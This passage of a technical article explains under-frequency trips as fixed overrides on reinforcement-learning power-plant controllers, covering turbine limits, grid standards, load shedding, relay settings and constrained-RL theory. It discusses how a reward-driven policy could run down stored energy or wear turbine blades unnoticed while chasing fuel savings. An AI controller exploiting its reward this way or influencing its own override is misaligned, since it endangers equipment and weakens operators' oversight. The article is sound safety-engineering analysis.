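# The under-frequency trip as a hard override on learned plant controllers

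## What an under-frequency trip does to a learned controller

An under-frequency trip is a protective device that disconnects an electrical generator from its network when the electrical frequency stays below a threshold for a set time, regardless of the plant controller's commands. It needs only a frequency measurement, a threshold, a timer and a circuit breaker. Power engineers installed such trips long before anyone proposed using machine learning to run a power plant.

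The trip is a hard gate, a fixed, non-learned rule that overrides a controller when a measured quantity crosses a limit. An interlock that shuts a fuel valve when a boiler overheats is another. Hard gates matter more when the controller is learned. An engineer can usually read a conventional controller and work out what it will do at 58 Hz. But a learned controller is typically a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in conditions that training seldom covered, such as very low frequency, which is rare on a well-run network.

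### Why frequency falls, and why turbines suffer

Most power stations make electricity with synchronous generators, whose rotors turn in step with the network's alternating current. On a 60 Hz network, a two-pole rotor turns 3,600 times a minute. A turbine drives the rotor, and the loads on the network (motors, furnaces, lamps) resist its rotation. The rotor's speed stays constant while the driving and resisting torques are equal.

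The wires store almost no energy, so when load exceeds what the turbines deliver, the difference comes immediately from the kinetic energy of the rotors, which slow down. Frequency is proportional to rotor speed, so it also falls until generation and load balance again. When generation exceeds load, the rotors speed up and frequency rises.

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply the machines' rated output. Generators rated at 100 MVA in total (megavolt-amperes, close enough to megawatts here) with H = 4 seconds store 400 megajoules, or about 110 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of a large electric car's battery. Only a small part of this is usable. Stored energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the rotors release about 8% of it, some 33 megajoules, as the frequency falls from 60 Hz to 57.5 Hz. A shortage of 10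 MW would use that up in a little over three seconds if nothing responded, though the exact course depends on the swing equation, which describes the rotors' motion.

Batteries and solar panels connect through power electronics and have no rotor in step with the network, so they add nothing to this store by default. More converter-connected equipment therefore means less inertia, which makes the dynamics faster, and *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*, a 2022 review by Chen, Qu and colleagues, lists this among the reasons for wanting new kinds of controller.

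Slow running harms the turbine before it harms the generator. The longest blades of a steam turbine, in its last stages, vibrate easily at their natural frequencies, so designers keep these away from the frequencies of the forces on the blades at normal speed. At 57.5 Hz, a two-pole machine turns at 3,450 revolutions a minute, which changes the frequencies of those forces. If one of them comes close to a natural frequency, the blades vibrate more and the metal fatigues. This damage adds up over the life of the machine, so ten short episodes can do as much harm as one long one, and manufacturers limit the total time a turbine may spend in the worst speed bands, often to minutes.

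Low frequency also slows the electric motors that drive many of a power station's own pumps and fans. Less feedwater and air then reach the boiler, so the station may deliver less power just when the network is short of it.

### Saving the machine and saving the network

The trip protects the blades by opening the generator's breaker, which disconnects the machine from the network so that it can shut down undamaged. But it also worsens the network's power shortage. If the network is 10 MW short and a generator delivering 20 MW trips, the shortage grows to 30 MW. The network also loses the energy stored in the rotor, so the frequency falls faster than before toward the trip threshold of the remaining machines. If they all have the same setting, the rest may trip within moments, leaving the site without power.

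Load shedding protects the network by reducing demand, automatically disconnecting consumers as frequency falls. A typical scheme has several stages, each with its own frequency threshold and preset block of load, and acts after a delay of around 0.2 seconds. In the case just described, shedding 10 MW early enough would have balanced generation and load, and no generator would have needed to trip. However, shedding also disturbs the network. If the block is much too large, generation exceeds load and frequency overshoots.

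Load-shedding relays and generator under-frequency trips can look alike on a wiring diagram, since both measure frequency and open breakers. Load shedding should come first, at the higher frequency threshold, so that the generator trips only when shedding has failed or has not been enough. By then, the trip is meant to protect the generator rather than keep the network running.

### The example plant

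The example from here on is an invented industrial site with its own 60 Hz network and no connection to a larger grid. An isolated network is the hard case because no distant power stations help cover a shortage, so the site's own rotors have to cover all of it.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | Isolated, industrial, 60 Hz |
| Synchronous generators | 100 MVA in total |
| Inertia constant (H) | 4 s, or 400 MJ of stored energy |
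| Other source of power | A battery |
| Controller | A learned policy that issues power set-points once a second |
| What the policy's reward favours | Low fuel cost and small frequency deviation |
| Load shedding begins | 59.0 Hz |
| Generators trip | 57.5 Hz |

Load shedding, the battery and the controller have only the 1.5 Hz between the last two rows to stabilise the network before the generators start to disconnect.

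### How the controller learns

The controller on this plant was trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trying actions and recording how well they turn out. Chen and colleagues describe the standard form. At each time step $t$, the plant is in some state $s_t$ and the controller picks an action $a_t$. The controller then receives a number called the reward, and the plant moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action.

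On the example plant a step lasts one second. The state holds the frequency, the output of each generator, the charge in the battery and the present load. The action is a set of power set-points, one per generator and one for the battery. The reward could take this form:

$$r_t = -c_t - w\,(f_t - 60)^2$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of the fuel burnt during that second, $f_t$ is the frequency in hertz, and $w$ is a weight the designer picks. With a large $w$, the controller burns more fuel to keep the frequency steadier.

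The policy, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps the state to an action. (Strictly, it may give a probability for each action, which is useful in training because it makes the program try things.) Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one minute ahead counts for about 55% of an immediate one, and a reward five minutes ahead for about 5%. A policy trained with these settings therefore gives almost no weight to most of an hour of lost production.

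Many training methods use the Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Under the Bellman equation, $Q(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $Q$ at the next step. Temporal-difference learning starts from a rough guess at $Q$ and, after every step, moves the estimate a little toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the following step. With enough repetition, these updates carry the effect of late events back to the early actions that caused them.

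Switching off one generator on a quiet night saves fuel, which raises the reward at once. The drawback comes later and only sometimes, when a large motor starts and the frequency dips further than it would have with the extra machine running. A good estimate of $Q$ includes both effects, but if the training runs contained too few motor starts, the learned value of switching off will be too high, and the algorithm will not detect the error.

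The theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A trip with a time delay breaks this assumption if the state holds only the quantities listed above, because at 57.4 Hz what happens in the next second depends on how long the frequency has already been below 57.5 Hz. Chen and colleagues recommend adding whatever known information the state lacks, though this makes the learning problem more complex. For this plant, that would mean adding the trip's timer and the position of each breaker.

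### Who has the last word

The proposed action is the policy's output, and the executed action is what the plant does after any override. The two are almost the same for nearly all of the plant's life. For example, the policy outputs 18 MW for a generator, the governor (a fast local controller on the turbine) adjusts the fuel valve, and the machine delivers about 18 MW.

Suppose the frequency drops to 57.3 Hz and stays there. The trip's relay measures frequency itself, many times a second, and should share as little as possible with the controller. When its timer runs out, the breaker opens. The executed action is then 0 MW, whether the policy is still proposing 18 MW for that machine or has raised its proposal to 25 MW in response to the falling frequency. The increase would be sensible if the generator were still connected.

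After an under-frequency trip, the unit's output stays at 0 MW even if load shedding stops the fall in frequency and brings it back to 60 Hz. The trip latches, so the breaker remains open until the unit is reset, normally by a person who has checked why it tripped. Even then, the machine must run up to speed and match the network's phase before it can reconnect. A safety filter is a much gentler form of override, because it replaces the controller's unsafe proposal with a safer one and lets the plant keep running.

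An under-frequency trip cancels one of the learned controller's actions and changes the plant it controls. If the tripped machine was one of four identical machines, the network now has 75 MVA of generators and 300 megajoules stored in their rotors. The same set-point error then moves the frequency a third further in the same time. A policy trained with few or no tripped units is now operating outside the conditions it was trained on, while the frequency is already low. If its state doesn't include the breaker's position, it will also keep issuing set-points for the disconnected machine and act as if that machine were still supplying power.

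The trip can override the policy, and in a sound design the policy has no output that can hold the breaker closed, lengthen the delay or reset the latch. It can affect the trip only through the plant, by keeping the frequency up.

### Learned controllers in real plants

The example plant is more advanced than current practice. Learned controllers do operate industrial equipment in 2026, but the few well-documented cases involve slow-moving processes, and much of what the press calls AI in power plants doesn't control anything.

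The AI products being adopted at American nuclear plants are language models that search documents, not learned controllers. An *IEEE Spectrum* report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), said that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had received the offer to integrate AI into their operations this year, and that most had accepted. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) described one product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), as a way for plant operators to find their way through massive amounts of paperwork. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA has two parts: a Knowledge Assistant, which answers plain-language questions from regulatory and industry guidance, and an Operating Experience Assistant. The *Spectrum* passage quoted by Slashdot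 also said that these models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Because they control no equipment, an under-frequency trip has no action of theirs to override.

Suppliers of control equipment are cautious too. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER about Yggdrasil, a Norwegian offshore oil and gas project that should begin production in 2027. Its owner hopes one day to start the platforms with one button, but the AI planned for the project only sends alerts and recommendations to planners and operators. Koch wants human operators to keep final authority and AI to fit in with deterministic control logic. He calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision. His company sells these systems, so he has little reason to understate what they can do.

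Research on reinforcement learning for electricity grids relies heavily on simulation and recorded data because, according to Chen and colleagues, operators of real grids generally do not allow policies that are not well trained, for safety reasons. Researchers therefore train policies on a simulator or, where no faithful simulator exists, on records of what the existing controllers did. Success in a simulator shows that a policy can control the plant as modelled, but if the model leaves out the relays, it does not show how the policy will behave when a real relay opens a breaker.

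In 2018, Google announced that a learned system was directly adjusting the cooling in some of its data centres, under operators' supervision. This is the company's own account, and it is too old to show how widely learned controllers are used this way now.

The best-documented plant is a chemical plant at Yokkaichi, where ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, purifies butadiene in a distillation column. Conventional controllers had never managed two of the column's valves well, so operators set them by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as they could. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier Yokogawa sponsored, describes the handover to a learned controller. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. They trained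 it further where its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's ordinary control system. The learned controller then began moving the valves itself.

The first test of direct control ran continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after about a year of operation and called it the world's first for reinforcement learning in direct control of a plant, based on a search of public sources by IoT Analytics. In 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the controller had run in routine production for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

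That is a serious record, though all of it comes from the customer and the supplier. The best-known figure, a 40% cut in steam, compares the policy with manual operation and covers only the steam formerly used to hold the liquid level. The claim of robustness is also a little shaky. Yokogawa stated that the same model could stay in use after changes made during a maintenance shutdown, but its *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

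Anyone designing a trip over a learned policy can learn more from the order of authority at Yokkaichi than from the savings. Rule-based limits confined what the policy could do. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said in Control Global. Four uneventful years are good evidence of how the policy behaves in normal running, but the companies have not reported how often, if ever, an interlock overrode it, so there is little evidence of how it behaves under override.

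The other large difference is that the process is much slower than the example plant's. Plant staff recalled in Yokogawa's account that nervous operators telephoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A column that people used to adjust every 15 minutes leaves time for such calls. On the example plant, a 10 MW shortage could take the frequency from 60 Hz to the trip threshold in a few seconds, which is enough time for the policy to make three or four decisions but too little for a person to make one.

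## Setting the threshold and the delay

The two main settings of an under-frequency trip are the frequency at which its timer starts and how long the frequency must then stay low before the breaker opens. This delay must be no longer than the turbine can tolerate at low frequency, but long enough to keep the generator connected through a disturbance, because the rest of the network needs it. Load shedding also has to take effect before the trip operates, but its relays and breakers may be too slow if the network's frequency falls fast enough.

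### What the turbine can stand

Much of the published method comes from General Electric. GE Vernova's *Load Shedding, Load Restoration and Generator Protection* reprints two of the company's papers, from 1968 and 1974. The later paper includes a curve of how long a steam turbine can run at each frequency before parts of its blading are likely to crack. There is no limit down to 59.4 Hz, but the limit is about 3.3 hours at 59.0 Hz, five minutes at 58.0 Hz, and seven seconds at 57.0 Hz. These are lifetime totals, so a turbine that has run for three minutes at 58.0 Hz has two minutes left at that frequency.

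The first cracks usually appear in the wires and covers that tie the blades together. These cracks don't wreck the turbine, but they change how the blades vibrate and can bring a natural frequency closer to normal running speed. The blades may fail later, during ordinary operation at 60 Hz.

The time limits for a real relay have to come from the maker of the particular turbine, not from a curve more than fifty years old. IEEE's *Guide for Abnormal Frequency Protection for Power Generating Plants* (2022) is the current general guide to applying these relays. The old figures still show that the permitted time shrinks very quickly over the last hertz or so.

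### What the grid requires

Tripping a generator early protects it but harms the rest of the network. In North America, the rule against this is PRC-024-4, *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators*. It is a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's large power networks. NERC's board adopted this version in October 2024.

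Attachment 1 of the standard has a curve for each of four interconnections, the large networks within which all generators turn in step. Each curve marks the edge of a "no trip zone", in which frequency protection must not disconnect the generator. The table compares the times from these curves with General Electric's 1974 turbine limits.

| Frequency | Turbine limit (lifetime total) | Eastern | Western | Quebec | ERCOT (Texas) |
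|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0 Hz | 3.3 h | 4 min | 3 min | 11 min | 9 min |
| 58.5 Hz | 30 min | 33 s | 3 min | 90 s | 9 min |
| 58.0 Hz | 5 min | 4.4 s | 30 s | 90 s | 2 s |
| 57.5 Hz | 50 s | none | 7.5 s | 10 s | none |
| 57.0 Hz | 7 s | none | none | 2 s | none |

The last four columns give the shortest time a generator must stay connected in a single disturbance. "None" means it may trip as soon as its relay has measured the frequency.

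Three of the curves are staircases, but the Eastern one is smooth. Between 57.8 Hz and 59.5 Hz, the minimum time in seconds at frequency $f$ is

$$t = 10^{\,1.7373f - 100.116}$$

At 59.5 Hz, the delay before the generator may trip is about 30 minutes. Each further drop of 0.1 Hz cuts the delay by a third, leaving two seconds just above 57.8 Hz, where the curve ends and the generator may trip at once. The curve has roughly the same shape as the turbine's own time limit, which also shrinks by a large factor with every half-hertz drop.

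A good setting lies between the grid's curve and the turbine maker's. NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Draft Standard PRC-024-1* (2011), a reply to the industry's objections to the first version, describes the drafting team's aim in these terms. The Eastern network leaves plenty of room between the two curves. At 58.0 Hz, a relay there must wait at least 4.4 seconds, and may wait for as much of the turbine's five-minute lifetime allowance at that frequency as the owner is willing to use. Quebec's rule leaves much less room, since a steam turbine with the 1974 limits would use 30% of that allowance in one disturbance that it must ride through.

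A generator may trip outside the no-trip zone but doesn't have to, and NERC does not require owners to install an under-frequency trip. Owners may set the trip inside the zone if the equipment can't meet the curve, but they must document the limitation and report it to the network's planners within 30 days. Having used up part of the turbine's lifetime allowance counts as a limitation, but having a relay that can't be adjusted finely enough does not.

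Some machines need this exception. GE's *Over/Underfrequency Limits and Protective Trip Relay for NYPA FitzPatrick #I* (1987) describes a relay for one nuclear unit in New York State that trips after 60 seconds outside the band from 59.6 to 60.2 Hz, even at frequencies where all four of today's curves require continuous operation. The reason was the failure of a similar unit, whose whole shaft had twisted back and forth at a natural frequency close to twice the electrical frequency, rather than any concern about the blades. The relay closes the steam valves and opens the breaker only after they have shut, because a turbine that loses its load while steam still flows can overspeed.

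The example plant is not connected to any of these networks, so none of the curves apply to it. Its threshold of 57.5 Hz is the frequency at which a generator in Texas is allowed to trip immediately. In the Western network or Quebec, the same threshold with a delay of a fraction of a second would break the rule.

### Shedding load first

The generator's threshold has to be far enough below the load-shedding stages to give them a chance to stop the fall in frequency first. For this reason, NERC's drafting team chose 57.8 Hz for generators and 58 Hz for load shedding. According to NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2010), the team writing the load-shedding standard adopted the same generator curves to coordinate the two sets of relays.

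NERC's standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to show by simulation, at least every five years, that their scheme can handle a generation shortfall of up to 25% of the load. The model must include any sizeable generator set to trip earlier than the standard curve, because those early trips can cause a scheme that otherwise looks adequate to fail.

The 1968 paper in GE Vernova's collection shows how to space the stages. The network in the paper has H = 5 seconds and starts shedding load at 59.3 Hz, with a delay of 0.3 seconds for the relay and 0.1 seconds for the breaker. If load exceeds generation by 10%, the first block disconnects when the frequency has reached 59.05 Hz. The second stage is therefore set at 58.9 Hz, just low enough that it doesn't trip when the first stage can correct the disturbance alone. The third and fourth stages are set in the same way,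 at 58.5 Hz and 57.9 Hz. The designer then checks all four against the worst case, a 50% overload, in which the last block disconnects at 57.35 Hz. That was acceptable for a network with a floor of 57 Hz, but it would be too late on the example plant.

How much load to shed depends partly on a judgement of how severe an overload could be. The paper advises shedding too much rather than too little when the worst overload is unknown. AEMO's *Under Frequency Load Shedding Requirements* (2023), the market operator's rules for the grid in south-west Australia, specify five stages of 15% each, or three-quarters of all load.

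### From the threshold to an open breaker

Every relay takes some time to act after the frequency crosses its threshold, because it has to measure the frequency over whole cycles. NERC gives three to six cycles, or 50 to 100 milliseconds, as the usual measuring window and forbids tripping instantly on an instantaneous reading. A nearby short circuit can shift the voltage waveform abruptly, and over a very short window the shift looks like a large change in frequency.

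The early electronic relay in GE Vernova's guide measures frequency using a crystal oscillator that produces two million pulses a second. The relay counts the pulses during each cycle of the network's voltage. It counts about 33,300 at 60 Hz and about 34,800 at 57.5 Hz, because each cycle lasts longer at the lower frequency. The relay responds only after three consecutive cycles below the threshold frequency, and the count of low cycles restarts if any cycle is not below it. An adjustable timer can extend the requirement to 80 cycles.

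Any deliberate delay follows the measurement, and the breaker then needs time to part its contacts and interrupt the current. On the example plant, the measurement window takes 0.10 seconds, the deliberate delay 0.10 and the breaker 0.08, so the breaker is open 0.28 seconds after the frequency crosses a threshold. The total is the same for load shedding and for the generators' trip.

### Relays that add up time at low frequency

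A timer that resets after each recovery protects a turbine poorly, because the damage from separate dips adds up. Suppose a relay trips after five seconds below 58.0 Hz. Twenty separate four-second dips would not trigger it, but they would use 80 seconds of the turbine's five-minute allowance.

A time-accumulation relay keeps a running total of the time spent at abnormal frequencies. Hitachi Power Grids' *Bay control REC670 Application manual* (2017) describes one that divides the frequency range into bands for continuous, restricted-time and prohibited operation, with limits taken from the turbine maker. The bands matter because turbines differ and because blade stress rises steeply near a natural frequency, reaching about 300 times its usual value at resonance, according to Hitachi Power Grids.

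To combine time spent in different bands, the 1974 General Electric paper uses a life-fraction rule. If the turbine has spent time $t_i$ in band $i$, and could survive a total of $T_i$ there, the share of its life used is

$$D = \sum_i \frac{t_i}{T_i}$$

One minute at 58.0 Hz uses a fifth of the five minutes allowed at that frequency, and six minutes at 58.5 Hz use a fifth of the 30 minutes allowed at that one. Together they use 40% of the blades' allowance, and the remaining 60% has to cover all later disturbances, at any frequency.

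This matters more than usual on the example plant, which has a single trip threshold. If load shedding stopped a fall in frequency at 57.6 Hz, the trip would not operate, and the turbine would use up its whole allowance in about a minute. A policy that saved fuel by tolerating frequent shallow dips could also wear out the blades without causing a trip. An accumulating relay would catch both problems, provided that it keeps its total when it loses power and nobody resets the total without inspecting the turbine.

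### How fast the frequency falls

The time available depends on the rate of change of frequency, which the swing equation gives. The spinning machines store energy $HS(f/f_0)^2$, where $S$ is their total rating, $f_0$ the normal frequency and $H$ the inertia constant. A power deficit $\Delta P$ drains this store, and differentiating the energy with respect to time gives, for frequencies close to normal,

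$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

The fall is twice as fast if the deficit doubles or the inertia halves.

Suppose the example plant has a load of 80 MW, of which the generators supply 60 MW and the battery 20 MW, and the battery's converter shuts down. No governor responds, and the first load-shedding stage disconnects exactly 20 MW. With H = 4 seconds, the frequency falls at 60 × 20 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 1.5 Hz per second. With H = 1 second, it falls at 6 Hz per second.

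| | H = 4 s | H = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency reaches 59.0 Hz | 0.67 s | 0.17 s |
| Frequency reaches 57.5 Hz | never | 0.42 s |
| Load-shedding breaker opens | 0.95 s | 0.45 s |
| Frequency at that moment | 58.6 Hz | 57.3 Hz |
| Generator breakers open | never | 0.70 s |

In the first case, shedding stops the fall more than 1 Hz above the trip threshold. In the second, the relays shed the same amount of load just as quickly, but the frequency drops by 1.7 Hz while they act. It falls below the trip threshold 0.03 seconds before the shedding breaker opens. Generation and load then balance, and the frequency stays at 57.3 Hz until the trip's timer runs out. The generators disconnect and the site loses power, even though load shedding worked as designed.

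Load shedding acts before the trip only if the frequency takes longer than 0.28 seconds to fall from 59.0 to 57.5 Hz. The frequency must therefore fall no faster than about 5.4 Hz per second, which for a loss of 20 MW requires H to be at least 1.1 seconds. The 0.2 Hz gap that NERC's drafting team chose would be far too narrow here, because even at 1.5 Hz per second the frequency would cross it in only 0.13 seconds.

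The straight-line calculation is pessimistic, as GE Vernova's guide points out, because motors draw less power as they slow down. Under the 1968 paper's assumptions about load and generator torque, with H = 1 second, the frequency would stop falling just under 57.6 Hz, barely above the trip. That margin is too small to rely on because real machines swing against each other as the frequency falls. In one of the paper's computer studies, the frequency at one point on the network initially fell at 3.5 Hz per second, while elsewhere it fell at an average of less than 1 Hz per second.

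Those swings are also the paper's reason for not shedding load as soon as the frequency starts to fall quickly. In that study, a relay at the fast-falling point would have measured a 15% loss of generation as almost 33% and shed far too much load. Waiting for the swings to average out would use up most of the time gained. Digital relays measure better than those of 1968, but they won't remove the swings, which are real movements of the rotors. Starting to shed at 59.3 Hz instead of 59.0 Hz would be simpler. On the straight-line estimate, this would stop the fall at 57.6 Hz, but it would also cut off consumers during some dips that would have recovered without shedding.

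### What is left for the policy to do

At H = 1 second, the site is lost 0.7 seconds after the battery. The policy acts once a second, so it can make at most one decision in that time, and a steam turbine could not follow the new set-point quickly enough to matter. At H = 4 seconds, shedding also finishes within one control step, but the generators are still connected at 58.6 Hz and the policy can help restore the frequency.

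So with low inertia, the policy affects the outcome only through the state it left the plant in before the failure. The policy may also have caused the low inertia. On a quiet night with a load of 40 MW, it could save fuel by shutting down three of four identical generators and running the last at 20 MW, with the battery supplying the other 20 MW. One 25 MVA machine with H = 4 seconds stores 100 megajoules, the same as 100 MVA of machines with H = 1 second, so if the battery failed, the frequency would again fall at 6 Hz per second. The frequency would stay at 60 Hz until then, so measuring it would not reveal the risk.

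A more cautious policy would keep a second machine running, which halves the rate at which frequency falls. If the two machines then supplied 30 MW between them, leaving only 10 MW to the battery, the rate after a battery failure would halve again, to 1.5 Hz per second. Spare generator capacity also helps, but mostly after the first second, when the governors can use it. As with motor starts, training will favour these precautions only if the simulator includes enough sudden losses. To avoid depending on that, a designer can set a minimum stored energy for the plant and forbid the policy to go below it.

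### Too soon or too late

Protection engineers call a trip dependable if it operates when the turbine needs protection, and secure if it doesn't operate otherwise. A longer delay makes the trip more secure but uses up more of the turbine's life.

The 1974 paper in GE Vernova's guide proposes five frequency thresholds for each machine, each with its own timer. The owner decides what fraction of the blades' life one disturbance may use up. Each timer is then set to that fraction of the time to damage at the next lower threshold, because the frequency could settle just above that lower threshold.

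| Threshold | 5% of life | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0 Hz | 1.5 min | 3 min | 6 min | 15 min |
| 58.5 Hz | 15 s | 30 s | 1 min | 2.5 min |
| 58.0 Hz | 2.5 s | 5 s | 10 s | 25 s |
| 57.5 Hz | 0.35 s | 0.7 s | 1.4 s | 3.5 s |
| 57.0 Hz | at once | at once | at once | at once |

Using fewer thresholds makes the scheme simpler but more likely to trip the generator unnecessarily. In the paper's worst case, the loss of a third of all generation, the frequency spends 1.75 seconds below 58.0 Hz and then recovers. With five thresholds and a 10% allowance, the 58.0 Hz timer is set to five seconds, so the generator stays connected. With only three thresholds, at 59, 58 and 57 Hz, the 58 Hz timer has to cover everything down to 57 Hz, so it must be set to 0.7 seconds, and the generator would trip in the middle of the recovery. In such a case, the paper recommends shedding more load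 so that the frequency doesn't dip as far, rather than leaving the turbine with less protection.

By this method, the example plant's deliberate delay of 0.1 seconds at 57.5 Hz looks too short, since it is well below even the 5% setting. Lengthening it to 0.7 seconds would not change the straight-line result at H = 1 second, where the frequency never recovers. On the real plant, however, load drops at low frequency, and this would probably bring the frequency back above 57.5 Hz in the extra time. Networks with more inertia can wait much longer. One of GE's relay manuals lists delays of 5 to 20 seconds as typical and requires only that they outlast brief dips without exceeding the machine's own limits.

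Duplicating the relays helps protect against relay faults. With two in series, both must operate to trip the machine, so one faulty relay can't cause a false trip, but it can block a trip that the turbine needs. Connecting them in parallel prevents one relay from blocking a trip but allows one faulty relay to cause a false trip. GE Vernova's guide describes a circuit that trips when any two of three relays agree, which tolerates one failure of either kind as long as each relay has its own timer. The guide also recommends separate protection for each generator, so that a false trip disconnects one machine rather than all of them.

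Everyone on site notices an unnecessary trip, and a few such trips give the staff a motive to bypass the relay. But damage from a late trip may stay hidden in the turbine blades until the next inspection. Complaints will therefore tend to lengthen the delay, so any change to it should be based on the turbine's limits rather than the latest unnecessary trip.

### Replaying recorded disturbances

Engineers can test a setting by playing voltage recordings from earlier disturbances into the relay through a test set, or into a software model of it, and noting whether and when it trips. A trip during an event from which the network recovered suggests that the setting is too sensitive. If the relay does not trip during an event that used more of the turbine's life than the owner accepts, the setting is too slow. NERC's drafting team used a similar method for the voltage curve in PRC-024, but with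 simulated events. It plotted several hundred of them on one graph, drew the curve from the traces and added a margin for unforeseen conditions.

The recordings must be detailed. A log with one reading a second could miss the entire fall in frequency at H = 1 second, and only the voltage waveform shows how the relay's measurement behaves during a short circuit. Waveforms also reveal some false alarms. When a line feeding a group of large motors opens, the motors can keep the voltage up for a while as they coast down, so a fast relay measures a falling frequency on a circuit that has already lost its supply. GE Vernova's guide suggests a delay of about 20 cycles, a third of a second, for load-shedding relays in such places.

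A replay is valid only until the moment the relay would have tripped, because the recorded network kept running with that generator connected. The engineer needs a simulation to find out what would have happened next. Severe events are also rare, so each one deserves a close look. NERC requires planners to assess, within a year, any event in which part of the network separates and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding. If the load-shedding scheme proves deficient, they must reassess its design within two years of the event.

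The installed relay must also have the setting that the engineer tested. Sciscento, in *Protecting the grid in normal and abnormal conditions*, counted 99 reported violations of PRC-024 and two related standards between January 2020 and November 2023 in the region covered by ReliabilityFirst, one of the bodies that enforce NERC's rules. The count does not measure false trips, and some violations were only missed deadlines. But the common causes included owners who didn't realise that the standards covered certain relays, and owners who never checked their contractors' work.

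Recordings made before a learned policy was installed may be a poor test of the setting, because the old operators may have run the plant differently. If they always kept four generators on and the policy often runs two, the same loss now makes the frequency fall twice as fast. A setting that passes every replay may then fail in service. The engineer should rerun the recorded losses in simulation with the lowest stored energy that the policy can choose, and do so again after each retraining.

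## Why the trip stays out of the reward

The example plant's reward has terms for fuel and frequency deviation, but none for the trip. A designer could easily add a large deduction for every second below 57.5 Hz. Even if the policy then learned to stay above that limit, the plant would still need the relay, because training can usually impose the limit only through a penalty or as an average, and neither is strict enough to protect a turbine.

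### Three ways to express a limit

The simplest way is a penalty. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the frequency is below 57.5 Hz in step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

$$r'_t = r_t - M x_t$$

where $M$ is the size of the penalty. This fixes an exchange rate between violations and everything else in the reward. If breaking the limit gains more than $M$, the policy with the highest total reward breaks it.

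A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations in a separate account. Training still maximises the expected reward $J(\pi)$, but only among policies that satisfy

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t x_t\right] \le d$$

The designer chooses the budget $d$, which caps the average amount of violation. Many algorithms enforce the cap with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, and search for the policy that maximises

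$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)$$

Lagrangian methods raise the multiplier $\lambda$ while violations exceed the budget and can lower it afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned penalty weight on constraint violation. So the policy still trains against a penalty, but the algorithm sets the penalty's size.

A gate leaves the optimisation alone and acts in the same way whatever the policy has learned.

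| | The designer sets | If training succeeds | If the policy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A price per violation | Violations occur only when they gain more than the price | No guarantee |
| Average-cost constraint | A budget for violations | Violations stay within the budget on average | No guarantee |
| Gate | A threshold and a delay | The breaker opens if the frequency stays low | The breaker still opens |

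The gate is guaranteed to protect the turbine only while the relay and breaker work. It does not keep the frequency up, which still requires good control and load shedding.

### What an average allows

Suppose the budget allows one second below 57.5 Hz per night, on average. A policy that causes no violation on 999 nights and then spends 1,000 seconds below the limit on the thousandth is within budget. But those 1,000 seconds are 20 times the lifetime allowance at 57.5 Hz in General Electric's 1974 curve.

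*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the same effect in a very small decision problem. The best policy caused exactly five units of damage in every episode when the damage limit had to hold with probability one, but the amount varied widely between episodes when the limit applied to average damage.

The average also runs over starting conditions. As *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out, this allows some states to remain unsafe, and replacing the mean with a percentile does not fix this. On the example plant, many safe days with four generators running could offset a few dangerous nights with only one.

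A stricter formulation, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, requires every run to stay within the budget:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t x_t \le d\right] = 1$$

Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, recommends choosing the type of constraint based on the consequences of violating it. Limits on average cumulative cost suit battery wear or thermal loading, where an occasional breach is acceptable. For grid frequency, Jin recommends the strictest type, a limit that must hold at every step with probability one.

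Stating such a limit is easier than training a policy to meet it. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and proves that an optimal policy for the modified problem satisfies the limit almost surely, but training a neural network only approximates that policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, never breaks its limit, even while learning. However, the designer must already know a strictly safe policy, and the limit applies to an average.

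On a real plant, equipment also fails at random. If the battery and two generators failed together, no set-point could hold the frequency, so no policy can satisfy the limit with probability one. With a budget of zero, $\lambda$ would keep rising.

### Learning the price

A common rule for updating the multiplier is

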